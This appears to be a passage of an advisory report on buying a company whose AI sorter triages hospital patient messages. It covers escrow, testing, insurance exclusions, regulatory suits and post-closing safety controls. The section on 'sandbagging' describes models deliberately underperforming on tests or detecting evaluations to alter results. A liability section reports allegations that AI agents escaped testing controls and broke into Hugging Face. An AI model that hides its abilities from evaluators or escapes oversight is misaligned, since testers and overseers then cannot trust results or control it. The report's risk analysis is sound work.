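An indemnity is a promise to cover stated losses. It can apply even if everything the seller said was true, so it suits hazards that both sides already know about. Reed Smith's list of indemnity subjects for AI deals includes harm the AI caused because of the target's conduct before closing. For systems designed to deceive evaluators, the firm would also include regulatory penalties, customers' claims and the cost of repairs.

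An indemnity usually has a maximum and a deadline, and it is worth only what the seller can pay. The founders may have spent the sale proceeds, or an investment fund that sold the company may have distributed them to its investors. The parties can therefore place part of the price in escrow, where a third party holds it until the claims period ends. Reed Smith recommends 18 to 24 months for AI risks, with clear rules for releasing the money.

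The July test shows how large an escrow might be. With no misses among 600 emergencies, it is consistent with up to 100 missed emergencies a year, which is 80 more than the target claims. Suppose 1 missed emergency in 20 causes serious harm, and each such case costs $2 million. Both of these figures are invented. The yearly loss beyond the claim could then be as high as:

80 × 1/20 × $2 million = $8 million

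Over 18 to 24 months, that comes to $12 million to $16 million. This is an upper bound on the average loss, because the sorter may well miss fewer than 20 emergencies a year, in which case the extra loss would be zero. But a single year could be worse. If serious injuries average four a year, about one year in 20 would have eight or more.

Two gaps could leave the buyer without this money. An indemnity for the target's conduct before closing may not cover the messages in the calculation, which the sorter will handle after closing. The buyer would have to negotiate that cover separately, and the seller could reasonably reply that the buyer will by then be able to repair or stop the sorter. Patients may also sue after the escrow money has been released, since many American states give them two years or more. The escrow agreement should therefore keep back enough for any claim or injury that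 the buyer has reported before the release date.

Even with a full escrow, up to four more people a year would be seriously hurt. Until there is better evidence, whether or not money is held in escrow, hospitals should read routine messages sooner.

### Testing before closing and withdrawing

More testing may be a cheaper way to deal with this doubt. Adding 2,395 emergencies to the original 600 would make 2,995, enough to support the claim if the sorter misses none. If each added case costs $50, an invented figure that mostly covers doctors' time, the extra test would cost about $120,000, or 1% of the smaller escrow. The seller has a reason to agree, because a good result would release its money from escrow.

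Reed Smith recommends a contractual right to run targeted attacks on the system before closing, under rules that protect the target company's trade secrets. The parties should agree in advance what counts as a material result and what follows from it, such as a repair by a certain date, a lower price, an indemnity or an end to the deal. The same approach works for tests that use ordinary messages.

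A rule that any miss ends the deal would be unfair to the seller. A sorter that misses 1 emergency in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through the extra 2,395 without a miss only about 30% of the time. It would have three misses or fewer about 97% of the time. A sliding scale therefore makes more sense:

| Result | Upper bound on missed emergencies a year | Beyond the claimed 20 | Upper bound on yearly loss | Escrow for 18 to 24 months |
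|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 600, no further test | 100 | 80 | $8 million | $12–16 million |
| No misses in 2,995 | 20 | 0 | None beyond the claim | None for this doubt |
| 1 miss in 2,995 | 32 | 12 | $1.2 million | $1.8–2.4 million |
| 2 misses in 2,995 | 42 | 22 | $2.2 million | $3.3–4.4 million |
| 3 misses in 2,995 | 52 | 32 | $3.2 million | $4.8–6.4 million |

Even with one miss, the extra test cuts the escrow by at least $10 million. The parties must set the number of messages before the test starts, or either side could ask to stop when the results favor it. They should also agree on how much of the test the evaluator will repeat if the target fixes the cause of a miss.

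If the results are worse, the buyer may want to withdraw. Reed Smith would allow this when tests reveal a fundamental misrepresentation or an undisclosed material risk. A buyer without a specific right to withdraw often has to rely on a general "material adverse effect" clause, which American courts interpret narrowly. In 2018 a Delaware court let the German healthcare company Fresenius abandon its $4.3 billion purchase of Akorn, a maker of generic drugs. Akorn's profits had collapsed, and its data were so unreliable that its statements about complying with drug regulations were false. The judge estimated the damage from the compliance failures at about $900 million, roughly a fifth of the agreed value.

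Few safety faults will do that much damage before closing. The buyer of the message sorter should instead specify which results let it withdraw from the deal, such as more than three misses in the agreed test or a second failed outage drill after repairs. Patients will still depend on the sorter if the buyer withdraws, so the confidentiality agreement should let the buyer warn hospitals or a regulator about a serious danger if the target won't.

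### Two meanings of sandbagging

AI researchers say a model is "sandbagging" when it performs worse on a test than it could. Deal lawyers say a buyer is sandbagging when it learns before closing that a representation is false, closes anyway and then claims for the breach. Both can come up in the same contract, so lawyers should define the word or avoid it.

Reed Smith's advice uses the researchers' meaning of the term but widens it to include people concealing what a system can do. The firm proposes that the target promise it has not designed, trained or instructed any system to hide its abilities or limits from evaluators. The target would also promise that its models contain no mechanism, deliberate or accidental, that is likely to detect a test and change the model's behaviour in a way that undermines the result.

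The sorter's maker can check its own instructions and sign the promise about design. It can't honestly vouch for the hidden mechanisms of a model it rents, especially since some leading models often write that they suspect they are being tested. If the seller signs anyway, the buyer gains someone to claim against but learns nothing about the model. The buyer would learn more by having its own team compare test and ordinary accounts.

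The governing law and the contract determine whether a buyer can claim for a breach it already knew about. A Delaware judge wrote in *Arwood v. AW Site Services* (2022) that the state generally permits such claims, but Delaware's Supreme Court had raised the question in 2018 without answering it. Under New York law, a buyer that closes after the seller itself has revealed the problem may lose the claim unless it expressly keeps its rights. Buyers therefore ask for a clause stating that their knowledge doesn't affect their claims, and sellers ask for one that bars claims for breaches the buyer knew about.

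The buyer may lose the right to claim for a fault that its own testing found if the seller successfully argues that the buyer knew about it. The buyer should still test carefully, but it should obtain a separate indemnity for each serious fault it has found, since an indemnity can apply even when the buyer knew about the fault.

A favourable contract clause doesn't justify the buyer keeping quiet about a hazard so that it can claim later. Patients would remain exposed to the hazard, and their lawyers could use the buyer's own report to prove that the buyer knew about it.

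### What insurers cover

Buyers often insure against false representations through representation and warranty insurance (RWI). The insurer pays for many breaches, so the seller can keep more of the price. Mosaic's *Buyer-Side Representations and Warranties Insurance Policy*, a specimen for American deals, assumes that the seller gives no indemnity. The buyer bears the first part of any loss, an amount that typically falls after 12 months. The form suggests three years of cover for most representations and six for the fundamental ones, such as who owns the company.

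If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to a policy like this, the buyer of the message sorter may have no one to claim against when a statement about the tests turns out to be false, except perhaps for fraud.

The quality of the safety review can affect the buyer's insurance cover. According to Taft's *Representations and Warranties Insurance*, the insurer reads the buyer's due diligence reports and expects the investigation to match the representations. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) says that an insurer may exclude only a known issue, such as a particular customer's claim, but may push for a much broader exclusion if the record is incomplete. Insurers may be reluctant to cover inaccurate outputs if the target can't show clear testing procedures and performance benchmarks. Fasken expects narrower cover to push the parties back towards repairs before closing, indemnities and escrow.

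RWI also normally excludes breaches that the buyer's team knew about when the policy began. The buyer already knows that the sorter might miss up to 80 more emergencies than the target claims, so it shouldn't expect the insurer to pay for them.

Injured patients and hospitals would claim under the target's liability insurance, and insurers have begun to remove AI from that as well. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions from ISO, an organisation whose standard wording many American insurers use:

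| Form | What it removes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from general liability cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for products and completed work |

A patient whose heart attack was missed would have a bodily injury, so the first and last forms matter to the sorter's maker. Whether they apply depends on the meaning of "generative artificial intelligence". Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports the definition as a system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text. The target could argue that its product only chooses one of three labels. The insurer could answer that a label is a response, and that the rented model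 underneath can write anything.

The insurer Berkley has an exclusion that is harder to dispute, which it calls "absolute". Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes a definition of AI that includes any machine-based system that infers how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which the sorter clearly does. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the exclusion is for policies covering professional errors and directors' liability, and it applies to products that incorporate AI. Policyholder Pulse notes that it also applies to statements and disclosures about AI, so a company could lose cover both for a missed emergency and for having advertised that the system would miss few.

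Observers disagree about how common such exclusions are. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, writes that insurers are rapidly adding them at renewal. *SPOTLIGHT*, a guide from the insurance broker Lockton, calls them the exception. A vice president at ISO's parent company, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The buyer can find out whether the target is affected by reading its policies and asking what the insurer plans to change at the next renewal.

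An older policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover the sorter. If the insurer proposes an exclusion, Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for bodily injury and negligence, and to replace vague phrases such as "arising out of". Companies can also buy special AI cover. Lockton describes a Munich Re policy that can pay when a model falls below an agreed level of performance, and a Relm policy that covers bodily injury when other insurance runs out or doesn't pay. Lockton's summary of Armilla's policy mentions model errors and property damage but not bodily injury, so a buyer would need to ask whether injury is covered.

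Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and a change of ownership often ends cover for later events. The buyer should arrange extended cover for claims about incidents before closing, and a new policy that starts at closing. Otherwise, if the patient from August sues the following spring, it's possible that no insurer will have to cover the claim.

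### Liability for safety statements

A company can be liable for what it says about safety as well as for what its product does. The FTC confirmed an inquiry into AI companies in September 2026 and demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands, which the agency then confirmed to CBS News. They cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators can use these records together to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

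The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. Intent isn't required, so an outdated safety figure on a website can be deceptive. Unfairness, the other main theory, requires substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Brinsa points out that speculative harm isn't enough.

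The eight states' cases against OpenAI, filed on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws, use similar ideas. The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims.

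California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Oregon sued OpenAI a day later in a case about teenagers and is seeking at least $2.035 billion (KLCC, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

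These are allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. The cases also concern a consumer product with millions of users, while the sorter's customers are hospitals, which would more likely sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. But a hospital's lawyers would try to prove their case in much the same way, by comparing the target's promises with its records.

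The buyer's own review adds to those records. It found that the evidence supports a rate of fewer than 5 misses in 1,000 emergencies. If the buyer keeps "fewer than 1 in 1,000" on the website after closing, it will be repeating a claim its own experts called unproven. The buyer should remove the figure on the first day.

### When the buyer inherits the target's liability

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company itself, which keeps its debts and legal liabilities. The patient from August can still sue the company, and any loss reduces the value of the buyer's shares. In a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the liabilities by law.

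A buyer that purchases only the software, contracts and other assets can usually avoid the seller's existing liabilities. American courts recognise exceptions, which vary by state. The buyer may become liable if it agreed to assume them, if the sale is in effect a merger, if its business is a mere continuation of the seller's, or if the seller used the sale to escape its creditors. Some states, including California, can also hold a buyer responsible for injuries from the seller's old products if the buyer continues to make the same product line.

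None of these structures protects the buyer from its own conduct. If it runs the sorter with a fault it knows about and a patient dies a month after closing, the death can lead to a new claim against the business it now runs. In an asset purchase, a buyer that takes over the hospitals' support contracts may also have to warn the hospitals about dangers in the version they already use. An asset purchase can also weaken safety, because the test records, staff and supplier's contract move to the buyer only if the agreement includes them and the other parties consent.

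### The first 90 days

One person at the buyer should own the safety case from closing. The owner should read the residual risks and either sign to accept them or restrict the service. Reed Smith recommends a committee of legal, security, product and safety staff to control model approvals and changes. But a committee can't respond to an emergency call at night, so the owner and the on-call engineer each need authority to stop the sorter without anyone else's approval.

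The buyer also needs the three people who ran the target's tests. Reed Smith suggests bonuses and shares to keep important staff, and structured sessions for passing on what they know. Part of each bonus could depend on a practical handover, in which the buyer's engineer would repeat the July test using only the written records. Any question the engineer had to ask would show that something was missing from the records.

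The terms of such payments can also make the product less safe. If a bonus depends on having few incidents, staff may stop reporting them. If the founders receive more money for each new hospital in the first year, they have a reason to oppose a suspension. The contract can reduce that pressure by excluding from the calculation any time the sorter is stopped for safety reasons.

For the first 90 days, the buyer should allow no new patient groups, no overnight use and no feature that answers patients. It should also keep the same model, cut-off and nursing arrangements, except for urgent safety repairs. If it changed all of them in one month and missed emergencies rose, the buyer couldn't easily tell which change was responsible.

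| By | Work |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The owner takes over, the website matches the evidence, and every hospital has a working emergency number |
| Day 7 | The buyer calls that number at night and checks that the overnight use has really stopped |
| Day 30 | The team searches the full logs for harm from long messages, tells the hospitals which patients to contact, and notifies insurers of possible claims |
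| Day 60 | An outside evaluator repeats the main test and the outage drill on the live version |
| Day 90 | The owner issues a new edition of the safety case and decides which limits to lift |

Every unfinished repair needs a named person responsible for it and a due date. The team should also record when each indemnity and the escrow expire, and review all incidents about two months before each expiry date, because even a valid claim is worthless if the buyer sends it late.

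The owner should write down the conditions for suspending the service before anyone is under pressure to keep it running. The earlier rule stops a version if the same cause leads it to label a second emergency as routine within a week. That rule wouldn't detect many misses with different causes, but the buyer can detect them by counting misses regardless of cause.

About 4,930 emergencies will arrive in 90 days. A sorter exactly at the permitted rate would miss about five of them on average, and would miss ten or more only about 3% of the time. Ten confirmed misses would therefore be good grounds for suspending the sorter. A sorter that missed 5 in 1,000 would reach ten in about five weeks. The count is reliable only if hospitals look for misses by checking what happened to patients whose messages the sorter marked as routine. If they find only half of the misses, the owner should act at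 six confirmed misses.

Other conditions need no statistics. The owner should suspend sorting if the supplier changes the model without warning, until the new version passes the tests. The same applies if the share of messages going to nurses suddenly halves and nobody can explain it. If the nurses' queue is overloaded, the owner should call in more nurses instead, because stopping the sorter would send even more messages to the same staff.

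Before ordering a suspension, the owner should check that the hospitals have staff ready for the fallback. The system should restart only when the owner and the clinical safety officer agree that the team has found the cause and that the repaired version has passed a new test. The sales team can explain what the delay is costing, but it shouldn't have a vote on the restart.
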